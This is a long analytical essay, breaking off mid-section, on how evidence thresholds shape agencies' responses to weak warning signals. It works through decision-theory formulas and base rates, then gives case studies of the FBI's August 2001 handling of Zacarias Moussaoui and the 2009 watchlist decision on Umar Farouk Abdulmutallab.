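# How intelligence and regulatory agencies handle weak warning signals when evidence thresholds are rigid

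## How evidence thresholds turn early warnings into action or delay

Intelligence services, police forces, health authorities and safety regulators receive far more warnings than they can follow up. Most have a harmless explanation, but a few are the first sign of an attack, an epidemic or a defective product. Agencies usually sort warnings by a written standard. A judge grants a search warrant when the evidence reaches a stated strength, a clinic reports a disease when the patient shows the features on an official list, and a regulator orders a product off the market once the risk passes a set figure. When a warning falls short of the standard, officials are often not allowed to act at all, even if they are worried.

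A weak signal is an early piece of evidence that is consistent with both a serious threat and harmless explanations. The business scholar Silberzahn gives the example of fertiliser in *Why you should not rely on weak signals to predict the future*. Police forces monitor who buys it because bomb-makers can use the nitrate, but many farmers and gardeners buy it too. An evidence threshold is the fixed amount or kind of evidence that an agency needs before it may or must act. There are two kinds. A reporting trigger is the condition that obliges or permits someone to pass information to an authority, as when a shopkeeper calls the police about a customer. An action threshold is the evidence needed for a measure that affects people or products, such as an arrest or a recall. An inquiry that confuses the two can blame the standard for arrests when the actual failure was that nobody called the police.

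### Why agencies fix a threshold at all

A fixed evidence threshold limits what the state can do on suspicion alone. This matters because a search, a travel ban or a product recall harms the person or firm it targets, and most weak signals point to someone innocent. A fixed threshold also makes for equal treatment, since two people with the same evidence against them should fare the same whichever official handles the file. It helps officials manage their workload too. As Silberzahn points out, an FBI agent sees strange things all day and has to choose which to pursue. Finally, a judge or an auditor can check whether an official had the evidence the rule required, which is much harder to do with a hunch.

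The drawback of a rigid evidence threshold is that it doesn't change with the stakes. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that criminal courts apply the same standard of proof to war crimes and petty theft. There may be good reasons for that in a trial, which decides whether to punish someone for a past event. But for a warning about something that has not happened yet, the consequences of being wrong matter a great deal.

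### The decision rule

Suppose an official must either act on a warning or leave it alone, and thinks that the threat is real with probability p. A false alarm, meaning action on a threat that was not real, costs F. A miss, meaning a real threat on which nobody acted, costs M. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving the warning alone has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

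p × M > (1 − p) × F, or, rearranged, when p > F / (F + M).

If a missed threat does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, an official should act whenever the probability of a real threat is above 1 in 1,000. An official who waits until the threat is more likely than not is using a threshold 500 times higher than those harms justify.

Medicine has the same rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out how a physician who cannot test any further should treat a patient once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. Put M for B and F for H and the formula is the one above. They add that physicians' actual thresholds often look quite different from the calculated ones, perhaps because people do not weigh benefits and harms in the way that the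 theory assumes. In criminal law the costs run the other way. Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer gives F = 10 and M = 1, and so a bar of 10/11, about 91%. (That bar does not guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The actual ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell.)

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied this kind of reasoning to Japan's surprise attack of December 7, 1941, on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. Their model follows an imaginary analyst who updates her beliefs every twelve hours from November 27 and decides each time whether to raise an alert. By their estimates, the Japanese carriers were more likely to be heading for Manila Bay (85.5%) than for Oahu (9.5%),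 and even on December 6 the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5%. The model still produces an alert for Oahu on December 2 because they treated an unwarned strike there as 100,000 times worse than an alert, which under the simple rule sets the alert threshold at a 0.001% chance of attack.

The weakness of the exercise is that its result is sensitive to this ratio. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no estimates of the relative costs of alerts and attacks in the American commanders' papers, so they supplied their own, which they say rest only on their sense of history. An agency therefore cannot use the rule to set its threshold until somebody has estimated F and M, at least to an order of magnitude. Most written thresholds contain such a judgment without stating it.

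The model also assumes that the official can only act or do nothing, when in practice the official can usually find out more without much difficulty. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds to allow for this. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor leaves the patient alone, above a higher "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats without further tests, and between the two the doctor orders the test. An agency can copy this with a graded response, in which mild, reversible steps need less evidence than drastic ones. With M still at 999, a step whose false alarm causes a loss of 1 (a phone call, say) needs a probability of 0.1%, while one whose false alarm causes a loss of 111 needs 10%.

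### Rare threats and repeated signals

How strong a signal must be to reach such a threshold depends on how probable the threat was beforehand. The odds that the threat is real, given a new piece of evidence, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that various legal criteria take the form of a likelihood ratio test, in which liability or prohibition follows when the strength of the evidence exceeds a set level.

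Suppose 10 people in a population of one million are dangerous. This proportion is the base rate, or how common real threats are among all the cases examined. A test catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 people. Only 9 of the roughly 10,009 flags are real, or about one in 1,100, which falls just short of even the 0.1% bar. If each false alarm does 1 unit of harm and each missed threat does 999, following up every flag causes about 10,000 units of harm and prevents about 9,000.

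If officials run the same test on 10,000 people whom the police already have some reason to watch, and all 10 dangerous people are among them, the test flags the same 9 along with about 100 others, so one flag in twelve is real. A rule of the form "act on a positive result" therefore sets a different threshold in every population where officials apply it, which is easy to overlook when the rule looks definite on paper.

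Real threats are rare enough that agencies are right to ignore most single signals, but that rarity does not justify ignoring several signals about the same person. Suppose the odds that a person is a threat start at 1 to 1,000, and three independent reports arrive, each five times as likely if the person is a threat as if they are not. Together, the reports raise the odds to 1 to 8.

| Reports taken together | Odds that the threat is real | Probability |
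|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 5 to 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Two | 25 to 1,000 | 2.4% |
| Three | 125 to 1,000 | 11.1% |

Suppose an agency acts only when it estimates the probability of a threat at 5% or more, and it receives three reports that each indicate 0.5% on their own. It will close the file three times if it judges each report separately, but would act on the third if it combined them. The boy who carried out the 2024 Southport attack had been referred three times to Prevent, the British programme that tries to divert people from terrorism, which is one sign that combining reports can matter in such cases.

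At 11.1%, the person is still harmless in eight cases out of nine, so the agency's next step should be one it could justify taking against eight innocent people. The 11.1% figure also depends heavily on the reports being independent. If the second and third merely repeat the first, the probability stays at 0.5%. If they add a little, so that once the first report is known each is 1.5 times as likely with a real threat as with a harmless person, the probability reaches only 1.1%. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model accounts for this by treating each source's reliability as an uncertain quantity that all of its reports share. For example, the US Navy had two radio stations listening for the Japanese fleet, and a fault at either one would have affected every report it sent.

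### Four ways a threshold can fail

An evidence threshold is too high for a given measure when it exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed threat. If F is 1 and M is 999, the formula gives 0.1%, so a 5% threshold is fifty times too high. Lowering it would catch more real threats but also cause more false alarms, and an agency can at least estimate the harm from those beforehand.

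In other cases, the threshold is set at a reasonable level, but the rule admits the wrong kind of evidence. If a health authority counts only laboratory-confirmed cases, fifty doctors' descriptions of the same strange illness count for nothing, and cutting the required number of confirmed cases from five to one doesn't help if nobody can order the test. A rule may also have no way to count the absence of a signal as evidence. In late November 1941, the Japanese carriers stopped transmitting, and by December 1 the Office of Naval Intelligence had concluded that they were still in home waters. The silence did fit that conclusion best. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the probability of silence at 0.8 if the ships were at home and 0.5 if they were near Oahu. That ratio is fairly weak, so the silence should have changed opinion much less than it did.

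Judging each report separately is a different kind of fault, because every official who closes a file can be applying the rule correctly to the evidence available. To fix it, the agency has to keep rejected reports on record, and someone has to look them up when a new one arrives. That means keeping files on people the agency has already cleared, which is a real burden on them and, in some countries, a legal problem.

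The remaining fault is in the reporting clock, meaning the time limit for a report and the event that starts it. If the clock starts only at confirmation, a firm can suspect a defect for months, report it two days after confirming it, and still be on time. By then it may be too late to prevent harm. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the defence of Oahu needed two days' notice, and their model counts any later warning as a miss, with the full loss. The intelligence scholar Wirtz argues in *The Key to Intelligence Success* that officials who wait until matters are clear are generally too late to act effectively.

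### Rival explanations of warning failure

Some missed warnings have causes other than evidence thresholds. Scholars of surprise attack have debated why warnings are missed for more than sixty years, and their main explanations have quite different implications for changing the rules.

Most of the argument starts with Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She wrote that "a mass and variety of signals" preceded the attack (quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*). The difficulty was picking out the signals that mattered from the noise, a much larger volume of misleading or irrelevant information. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling called the failure "a supremely ordinary blunder" (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). If noise is the problem, a lower evidence threshold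 can make things worse, because it lets in more noise along with the signals. An adversary can also add noise on purpose. Silberzahn mentions that Osama bin Laden was known for spreading rumours of attacks to exhaust Western services.

Silberzahn draws a different lesson from Wohlstetter. In his reading, the Americans had all the signals they needed but lacked the right hypothesis. An attack on a base so far from Japan seemed absurd, so nobody read the evidence with it in mind. Schelling's foreword, excerpted on the website of the bookseller Powell's, supports him by locating the danger in "a poverty of expectations" rather than in unskilled reading of signals. A threshold is of little use in such a case, because evidence never accumulates toward a possibility that no one is considering. But the historical claim is too strong. Blum and Paté-Cornell cite a study of March 31, 1941 in which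 two American commanders in Hawaii, Martin and Bellinger, described a sudden raid on the ships and naval installations at Oahu and its consequences. Analysts seem to have kept naming the most likely targets (Thailand, Malaya, the Netherlands East Indies) and dropped an unlikely but ruinous one. For this reason, Proctor (2024) argues in *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, that warning needs a mindset focused on possibilities over probabilities, in contrast to analysts' usual habit of reporting what is most likely. The decision rule leads to much the same conclusion numerically.

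The political scientist Richard Betts is more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgment is ambivalent and reforms decay. The standard remedies, such as worst-case analysis or a devil's advocate, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. One of his notes gives the example of Israel, whose command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. Nothing happened in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost the credibility to argue with his intelligence officers in October, when he was right. F in the decision rule is therefore not constant, because every false alarm makes the next true one harder to argue for. An agency that lowers its threshold without allowing for this will overestimate what it gains.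 Betts was still pessimistic in a later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, where he wrote that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print*, 2007).

Betts also thought that the worst mistakes lie with leaders more than with analysts, and other writers have centred their explanations on this. An undated essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, uses the term "Warning Paradox" for cases in which a correct warning reaches the people in charge and they do not act in time. The essay offers three reasons. A leader who acts on a wrong warning faces visible, personal consequences, while the blame for inaction spreads over a whole institution. Many leaders have little training in turning a probability into a decision. And no office is responsible for the step between the warning and the response. The first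 reason fits the decision rule. If a false alarm does society 1 unit of harm and a missed warning does 999, the threshold for acting should be 0.1%. But if the official personally feels those harms as 10 and 90, the official's private threshold is 10%, a hundred times too high, whatever the written one may be.

The essay draws on nearly thirty years in American intelligence, which may explain why it faults the officials who receive intelligence. Whether its main example counts as a failure depends on the definition. American agencies predicted Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but the essay treats the case as a failure to turn warning into action because the heaviest sanctions came only after the invasion began. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) counts the same case as a warning success because the Biden administration received the warning, accepted it and considered what to do.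 It proposes grading analysis, communication and political reception separately, on a scale from full success to complete failure. Separate grades are useful for studying thresholds because lowering a threshold can help only where the threshold stopped the warning. It would have changed little for the French and German governments, which had the American warnings on Ukraine and did not believe them.

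### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something ended to overrate how predictable it was. A reader who knows that the carriers were sailing for Hawaii sees the radio silence as an obvious clue, but an analyst on December 1 also had to consider another good explanation for it. The bias affects careful work too. Blum and Paté-Cornell drew their probabilities loosely from documents of the time, but they chose the costs that produce the December 2 alert some seventy years later, when they knew which target the Japanese had picked. They call their analysis illustrative, and it is best read that way.

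The record also suffers from selection bias, because inquiries follow disasters and so mostly document failures. Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that successes may go unnoticed even inside the government, because a non-event attracts no attention and it is hard to prove that a forecast averted anything. Some successes even look like mistakes. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict a war and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the prediction turns out false and the analysts lose credit for it.

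This matters for thresholds because studying attacks alone cannot show how strong a warning sign is. If an inquiry examines ten attacks and finds that all ten attackers had behaved oddly at work, it learns the probability of odd behaviour among attackers but not among everyone else, and the likelihood ratio requires both. The signal is strong if odd behaviour is rare among harmless people and close to worthless if half the workforce behaves oddly, but the ten files would look identical in either case. In the example of the million people, an inquiry after an attack by one of the 9 whom the test had flagged would find the flag and ask why nobody followed it up, but its report would not mention the other 10,000 people with the same flag.

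## August 2001: the FBI and the search warrant for Zacarias Moussaoui

On August 15, 2001, a manager at a flight school near Minneapolis telephoned the local FBI office about a student named Zacarias Moussaoui. The school trained airline pilots in simulators, and Moussaoui was learning to fly a Boeing 747-400 although he had no pilot's licence. Agents detained him the next day and stored his laptop and papers, but did not search them until September 11, after al Qaeda hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Moussaoui pleaded guilty in 2005 to conspiring with al Qaeda in the plot and received a life sentence. The fullest account of those four weeks is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006), which uses false names for most of the officials.

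### What the Minneapolis office knew

The school's students were usually pilots whose airlines paid for their training. Moussaoui had paid more than $8,000 in cash, and he said that he only wanted to learn to take off and land, as "an ego boosting thing". Newspapers later reported instead that he had no interest in taking off or landing. His instructor told agents that Moussaoui had about 50 hours' experience in light aircraft and hoped to fly a simulated trip from London to New York. He was also unusually interested in the autopilot panel and seemed surprised that the cabin doors could not open in the air.

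A wealthy enthusiast might have behaved as Moussaoui did, but the case agent could not see why someone who wanted a "joy ride" would let the computer do the flying. The agent, whom the Inspector General calls Henry, was a former naval intelligence officer with a pilot's licence. Moussaoui had also overstayed his permitted 90 days in the country, which was enough to arrest him. A supervisor at FBI headquarters suggested watching him first to learn who his associates were. But the Minneapolis field office did not want him to have another lesson, and immigration agents arrested him on the afternoon of August 16.

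The arrest produced more weak signals. Moussaoui had deposited $32,000 in cash when he arrived in the United States and could not convincingly explain where it came from. He had recently spent two months in Pakistan, which Henry knew was a route to terrorist training camps in Afghanistan. The agents found one knife in his pocket and another in his companion's car. The companion, Hussein Al-Attas, called Moussaoui extremely religious and said he "may have heard" him plan to kill people who harmed Muslims and to die a martyr. Moussaoui refused to let anyone search his bags. Henry later said he was by then "a hundred percent" convinced that Moussaoui meant to use an aircraft for destruction.

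The office had little time to prove it, because immigration officials signed a deportation order on August 17 and told the agents they could hold Moussaoui for only seven to ten days.

### Two warrants with different tests

The agents could seek either of two kinds of warrant. To issue a criminal search warrant, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described probable cause as a "fair probability", judged from the "totality of the circumstances". The standard has no official percentage, but it requires much less than proof and lets judges draw reasonable inferences from indirect evidence.

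The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 also requires probable cause, but under the Act a secret court must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Terrorist groups count as foreign powers, and the Act's legislative history suggests that two or three people acting together could be enough. An agent must have a "knowing connection" to the group that makes him likely to do its bidding. In 2001, therefore, strong evidence that a foreigner was planning an attack by himself did not meet the Act's test, though it might well have justified a criminal warrant.

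Henry's office first wanted the criminal warrant. On the evening of the arrest, his acting supervisor, "Gary", paged the duty prosecutor. The prosecutor later told the Inspector General that he had thought there was already probable cause and would have gone to a judge that night. Gary told him that the FBI no longer needed the warrant immediately because it was holding Moussaoui's belongings.

Because the agents had opened an intelligence investigation, Justice Department procedures from 1995 also required them to get permission through headquarters before discussing it with local prosecutors. These procedures were part of the so-called wall between intelligence and criminal work. Courts and the Department had interpreted the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to require that a warrant's primary purpose be gathering intelligence, and officials feared that the secret court would see contact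 with prosecutors as a sign that the warrant was really meant for a criminal case.

Henry asked for the permission in a 26-page memorandum that headquarters received on August 20. The memorandum went to the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, which handled Islamist suspects with no known group affiliation. Henry says the unit chief, "Don", called the evidence of a crime "shaky" and forbade him to open a criminal case. Don denies forbidding it but agrees he warned that if a request for a criminal warrant failed, the FBI could not then get one under the surveillance act. FBI officials called this problem the "smell test". Coleen Rowley, the Minneapolis office's legal adviser, also recommended seeking a warrant under the surveillance act. She thought a judge would probably sign a criminal warrant, but that the local prosecutors demanded more than probable cause. The prosecutors deny this.

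Seeking the warrant under the surveillance act was reasonable only if that was the easier route. The Inspector General found that nobody had checked whether the office could connect Moussaoui to a foreign power in the few days available.

### The search for a "recognized" group

On August 22 the French authorities reported that Moussaoui had recruited a friend to fight in Chechnya. The friend, who died there in 2000, had worked for Ibn Khattab, a leader of the Chechen rebels fighting Russia. The Minneapolis office now had a link to an armed group, but "Martin", the headquarters supervisor on the case, replied that it needed a link to a "recognized" foreign power, meaning one that the Justice Department had already named in an application to the court. He believed that the Department had never named the Chechen rebels, whom his unit regarded as one side in a civil war. He also believed that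 building a case for a new group would take months.

FBI agents in Minneapolis then tried to link Moussaoui to al Qaeda through Khattab. A CIA employee described Khattab as "a close buddy" of al Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, from their earlier fighting days. FBI headquarters replied that, according to the latest intelligence, Khattab did not take orders from bin Laden.

The Act does not require a group to be recognised, or even to have a name. Martin's rule was a working assumption about what the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, the Justice Department office that took applications to the court, would accept. Nobody asked that office about Moussaoui. Martin instead consulted four FBI lawyers, briefing each orally and making clear that he thought the evidence was insufficient. None of them read Henry's memorandum. The last was Marion Bowman, the FBI's senior national security lawyer,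 who said on August 28 that encouraging a man to fight for the rebels did not make Moussaoui their agent, even if the rebels counted as a foreign power. Martin told Minneapolis that it would have to show Moussaoui was an "integral part" of a terrorist organisation. The law does not require that, and Bowman says he never gave that advice.

By then the two offices were barely cooperating. According to Gary's notes of a call on August 27, he said he wanted to stop Moussaoui from crashing an airplane into the World Trade Center, and Martin replied that all Minneapolis had was "a guy interested in this type of aircraft". Martin told the Inspector General that he never heard Gary make the World Trade Center remark in August. In another call that day, according to the same notes, Gary asked what anyone was doing about the loophole for suspects who belonged to no known group, and was told that it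 was not for him to worry about.

Bowman's opinion ended the request under the surveillance act. It also removed the main objection to seeking a criminal warrant, which was that a refusal would damage the surveillance application. Neither office raised the idea of a criminal warrant again. Henry said that it had not occurred to him, and Gary said that he had expected headquarters to refuse permission. Instead, they arranged to deport Moussaoui to France, where the police could search his belongings. Martin was still settling the details by e-mail twelve minutes before the first airliner struck on September 11.

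The FBI obtained a criminal warrant later on September 11. The agents' affidavit also described that day's attacks, so the warrant doesn't show that a judge would have signed one in August.

### The Phoenix memorandum

Headquarters also had a memorandum that might have changed the lawyers' advice. Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, had written it on July 10, 2001. According to *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication*, a chapter of the Inspector General's review, Williams believed that bin Laden was coordinating an effort to send students to American civil aviation colleges. He based this on what he called an "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators attending such schools in Arizona.

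Williams asked the FBI to compile a list of civil aviation schools, establish contact with them, discuss his theory with the other intelligence agencies and seek authority to obtain visa information on people applying to the schools, according to Capital Research Center's *The Troubled History of the FBI and the 9/11 Attacks*. None of these measures would have required evidence against any particular student, and the first two were little more than clerical work. Visa checks on every applicant would have been more intrusive, but far less so than surveillance.

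He addressed the memorandum to the headquarters units that dealt with bin Laden and with radical fundamentalists, and to the New York office. The heads of the two units did not see it before September 11, and New York took no action. Analysts at headquarters sent it to one other field office and closed the request in early August, intending to return to it later. The request failed because the people with authority to grant it never read it, not because a rule required too much evidence.

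The memorandum surfaced again on August 22, when "Robin", the analyst working with Martin, searched the FBI's files for Khattab's name. The search found it because Williams had mentioned a suspect with pictures of Khattab and bin Laden on his wall. Robin printed the memorandum but told nobody about it. She later said the pattern did not seem significant because there were thousands of Middle Eastern men in American flight schools. Her argument about base rates was sound, but Williams had written about a much smaller group, people the FBI already had some reason to investigate.

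Three of the four lawyers told the Inspector General that the memorandum would have changed how they responded, though it would not have settled the warrant question. Two of them, including "Susan", would have taken the case to the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, and the third would have pressed Minneapolis to follow up its leads. The fourth, Bowman, thought it would have made no difference. Susan remembered asking whether the FBI knew of anyone sending people to the United States for flight training, and being told no. Martin did not remember the question, and Robin said Susan never raised the subject.

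### Too strict a law, or too strict a reading?

The evidence mostly supports the view that the failure occurred because officials applied a stricter test than the one in the surveillance act, rather than because the act set its threshold too high. It does not prove that a correct reading of the act would have produced a warrant.

The demands for a recognised group and an integral role both went beyond the statute. There were signs of excessive caution before the Moussaoui case too. In May 2000 a Justice Department review of another investigation noted that the secret court had never turned down an application from the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review. The reviewers inferred that the office was demanding "PC+", somewhat more than probable cause. The perfect record could also mean that the FBI sent the office only strong cases, but people at every level of the FBI complained about the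 office's caution.

Officials had also applied the same Act less strictly when they were more afraid of an attack. James Baker, who headed the office when the Inspector General interviewed him, said it had pursued warrants aggressively around the turn of the millennium and the court had approved a significant number in less than a month. According to Gary's notes, Martin said that a year or so earlier "we could have rammed this through".

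Headquarters also judged the facts one at a time, which the Supreme Court's definition does not permit. In a recorded call that Al-Attas made from detention, an imam said he had heard "you guys wanted to go on Jihad", and Al-Attas replied, "Don't talk about that now." Don gave the remark little weight because "jihad" has several meanings, and did the same with a will found in Al-Attas's belongings because many Muslims write one. Each point is fair on its own. But the remark and the will, combined with the cash, the trip to Pakistan, the French report and the flight training, could have supported an inference that no single fact did.

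The officials also had personal reasons for caution. In 2000 the Justice Department had told the court about errors in some 75 surveillance applications, and in 2001 the court barred an FBI supervisor from appearing before it. An internal investigation was still under way that summer. In June, Martin warned Henry about another case, writing, "There are a few folks looking for scalps these days." An agent could damage his career by sending a faulty application, but few people would ever hear of one he decided not to send. Martin and Robin denied that the investigation had made them timid, but the Inspector General concluded that it had probably made agents wary of unusual cases.

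The best argument for the officials is that the case was doubtful. Baker reviewed the papers afterwards and called it "not a slam dunk". He thought the FBI might have presented Moussaoui and his associates as an al Qaeda cell, or as a small foreign power in themselves, but could not say what he would have decided in August 2001. Bowman's objection also had a basis in the Act, which requires the target to be someone's agent. Hindsight bias makes the Minneapolis agents look better, and their office already had a reputation at headquarters for saying "the sky is falling". Knowing how often they had been equally certain and wrong would make it easier to judge how much weight their certainty deserved.

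The Act itself had a weakness, because it applied the same test to one search of the bags of a man in custody as to months of secret surveillance of a free person. If Moussaoui had been innocent, the search would have done much less harm than such surveillance, so by the decision rule it should have needed less evidence.

The official inquiries put more weight on how the FBI had used the law. The Inspector General concluded that before the attacks the FBI had "failed to use the FISA statute fully", referring to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Leahy, Grassley and Specter (2003), three senior members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published their findings in *Interim Report on FBI Oversight in the 107th Congress*. According to Salon (2003), their main criticism was that officials as senior as the FBI's director did not know the surveillance law and were still applying too stringent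 a standard almost a year and a half after the attacks. They also blamed secrecy, poor training and bureaucratic bottlenecks, according to Government Executive's *Bipartisan group of senators bashes FBI, files oversight bill* (2003).

Part of the delay came from waiting for information from Britain, not from how anyone interpreted the Act. The FBI's London office asked the British authorities about Moussaoui on August 21. Their answer, that he had attended an al Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan, reached the FBI only on September 12 and 13, after the attacks. It would have supplied the link to a recognised group that headquarters wanted. The FBI's representative in London said a wait of 10 to 15 days was normal, but the deportation timetable did not allow for it.

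The Act also did not prevent the FBI from warning other agencies. Henry drafted a threat assessment for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, which said that Minneapolis believed Moussaoui and others were preparing to seize a 747. Martin told the Minneapolis office not to send it because headquarters was issuing its own message that day, September 4. That message included many of the facts but left out the suspected hijacking plan. Henry briefed the FAA's local office in person the next day. Don explained that the FBI was then a "case driven, fact specific" agency that did not usually speculate. That habit is sensible when preparing a prosecution, but because of it the FAA's national staff did not get the agents' main conclusion.

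### What a search might have found

When agents finally searched Moussaoui's belongings, they found a 747 cockpit manual, two training videos, a flight simulator book and seven notebooks about aviation. The Inspector General reports that the belongings contained no warning of an imminent attack, and that no plans, letters, names or addresses in the computer or notebooks linked him directly to the hijackings. The search still produced information that investigators followed up and prosecutors used to indict him three months later.

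Whether a warrant would have exposed the plot is conjecture. The 9/11 Commission wrote in *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its report, that an all-out investigation could conceivably have uncovered Moussaoui's connection to Ramzi Binalshibh, who was coordinating the plot from Germany. That would have required quick and substantial help from the German government. The Commission also suggested that publicity about the arrest might have derailed the plot, which would not have required a search. A warrant in the last week of August would have given the FBI about two weeks to trace the connection, at a time when counterterrorism officials were already receiving "frequent but fragmentary" reports of threats. Two weeks might have been enough, but it is hard to call that likely.

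### Changes after 2001

The first change came in October 2001, when Congress addressed the wall through the Patriot Act. The act required gathering foreign intelligence to be "a significant purpose" of a warrant rather than "the purpose", and expressly allowed intelligence investigators to consult prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission wrote that removing the wall "has opened up new opportunities for cooperative action", in a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2005). The Justice Department also became much more flexible about which groups it would name as foreign powers. That change needed no legislation, which is further evidence that much of the old threshold had come from practice.

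Congress then took up Gary's loophole. On June 5, 2002, Senators Schumer and Kyl introduced a bill to cover the "lone wolf", a foreigner who engages in international terrorism or prepares for it without any provable tie to a group. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that such people could carry out devastating attacks alone. The proposal became law in December 2004. It excluded American citizens and permanent residents and kept the standard at probable cause.

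This amendment probably would not have changed the outcome in August 2001. The FBI would no longer have needed to connect Moussaoui to the Chechens or al Qaeda, but it would still have needed probable cause to believe that he was preparing an act of terrorism. Headquarters doubted that too, and on August 24 Martin told a CIA manager that there was "no indication" that Moussaoui or Al-Attas had "plans for nefarious activity". In any case, Moussaoui was a member of al Qaeda, not a lone wolf, though the FBI did not yet know it.

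The Justice Department repeatedly told Congress that it had never used the amendment, and Congress let it lapse in March 2020. The lack of use suggests that few suspects fell outside the original definition once officials were willing to name small or loosely organised groups. It does not prove that the amendment was pointless, because a power can be worth having for a rare emergency.

FBI headquarters had understated the evidence against Moussaoui to its own lawyers, but in four applications from 2016 and 2017 to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, the FBI made the evidence look stronger to the court than it was. In December 2019, the Inspector General reported 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. For example, FBI staff had left out information about Page's earlier relationship with another American intelligence agency, which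 bore on whether his contacts with Russians were suspicious.

About 75 faulty applications were disclosed in 2000, before practice loosened in 2001, so the looser practice cannot be the whole explanation. A more lasting problem is that the secret court normally hears only the government, and the target does not know about the application and so cannot contest it. Raising the threshold would do little to protect someone like Page if the FBI could still meet it by leaving out evidence in his favour.

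## December 2009: a father's warning and the United States terrorist watchlist

On November 18, 2009, the Nigerian banker Umaru Mutallab went to the US embassy in Abuja to warn officials about his son. On Christmas Day the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam as it descended towards Detroit. The explosive hidden in his underwear caught fire but did not detonate, and the crew restrained him. He was 23 and was working for al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. He had a valid US visa and was not on the terrorist watchlist.

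American officials could have kept Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab off the aircraft without a judge's approval by putting his name on a list. The basic standard for the watchlist was lower than the probable cause the FBI had needed to search Zacarias Moussaoui's bags.

### From the embassy to the database

In the summary of a review published two weeks after the attack, the White House (2010) wrote that Mutallab had told embassy officers his son might have come under the influence of extremists, whom he could not identify, and planned to travel to Yemen. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010), embassy officers suspected "involvement with Yemeni-based extremists" and recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding flights.

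The State Department searched for a visa under his name, but someone had misspelled the name, so officials believed he had no visa when he had held one since June 2008. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought the consular officer would probably have found it by searching for his passport number or using "fuzzy logic", which also returns near matches.

The embassy sent its cable to Washington as a nomination for the watchlist. Officials at CIA headquarters and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which Congress created in 2004 to combine the government's intelligence on terrorism, decided the evidence was too weak. They entered Abdulmutallab in a general database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), but did not recommend him for any of the lists that airlines and border officers used.

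### The ladder of standards

TIDE was the bottom level of a system with four levels, each with a stricter standard than the one below it.

| Level | Effect on the person | Standard in 2009 | What was missing for Abdulmutallab |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Little by itself, as analysts were its main users | Some information suggesting a link to international terrorism | Nothing |
| Terrorist Screening Database (the watchlist) | Visa, border and police officers can see the name | Reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism, and enough personal details to identify the person | A second source, or facts tying him to a terrorist group |
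| Selectee List | Extra searches at the airport | Separate criteria, which were secret | A place on the watchlist, and whatever more the criteria required |
| No Fly List | The airline refuses boarding | A known or suspected terrorist who poses an imminent threat to aviation or national security | Evidence that he was about to attack |

The wording of the watchlist and No Fly standards comes from Timothy Healy, who ran the FBI-led Terrorist Screening Center, the office that maintains the watchlist. The Christian Science Monitor's *How the US terrorist watchlists do (and don't) work* quotes his written testimony for a Senate hearing held sixteen days before the attack. Healy said that officials must give "due weight" to reasonable inferences from the facts, but that guesses and hunches were not enough. (The same article has Abdulmutallab "apparently" flagged for the watchlist itself. Both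 official inquiries contradict this.)

That standard, read literally, might have covered a father's report about his own son. But the rules also required more than a tip from a single source, according to a Washington Post article of December 2010, reposted by Media Roots as *1 tip enough to put name on terrorist watch list*. Ordinary criminal law is less strict. In *Adams v. Williams* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed a policeman to stop and search a man on the word of one informant he knew.

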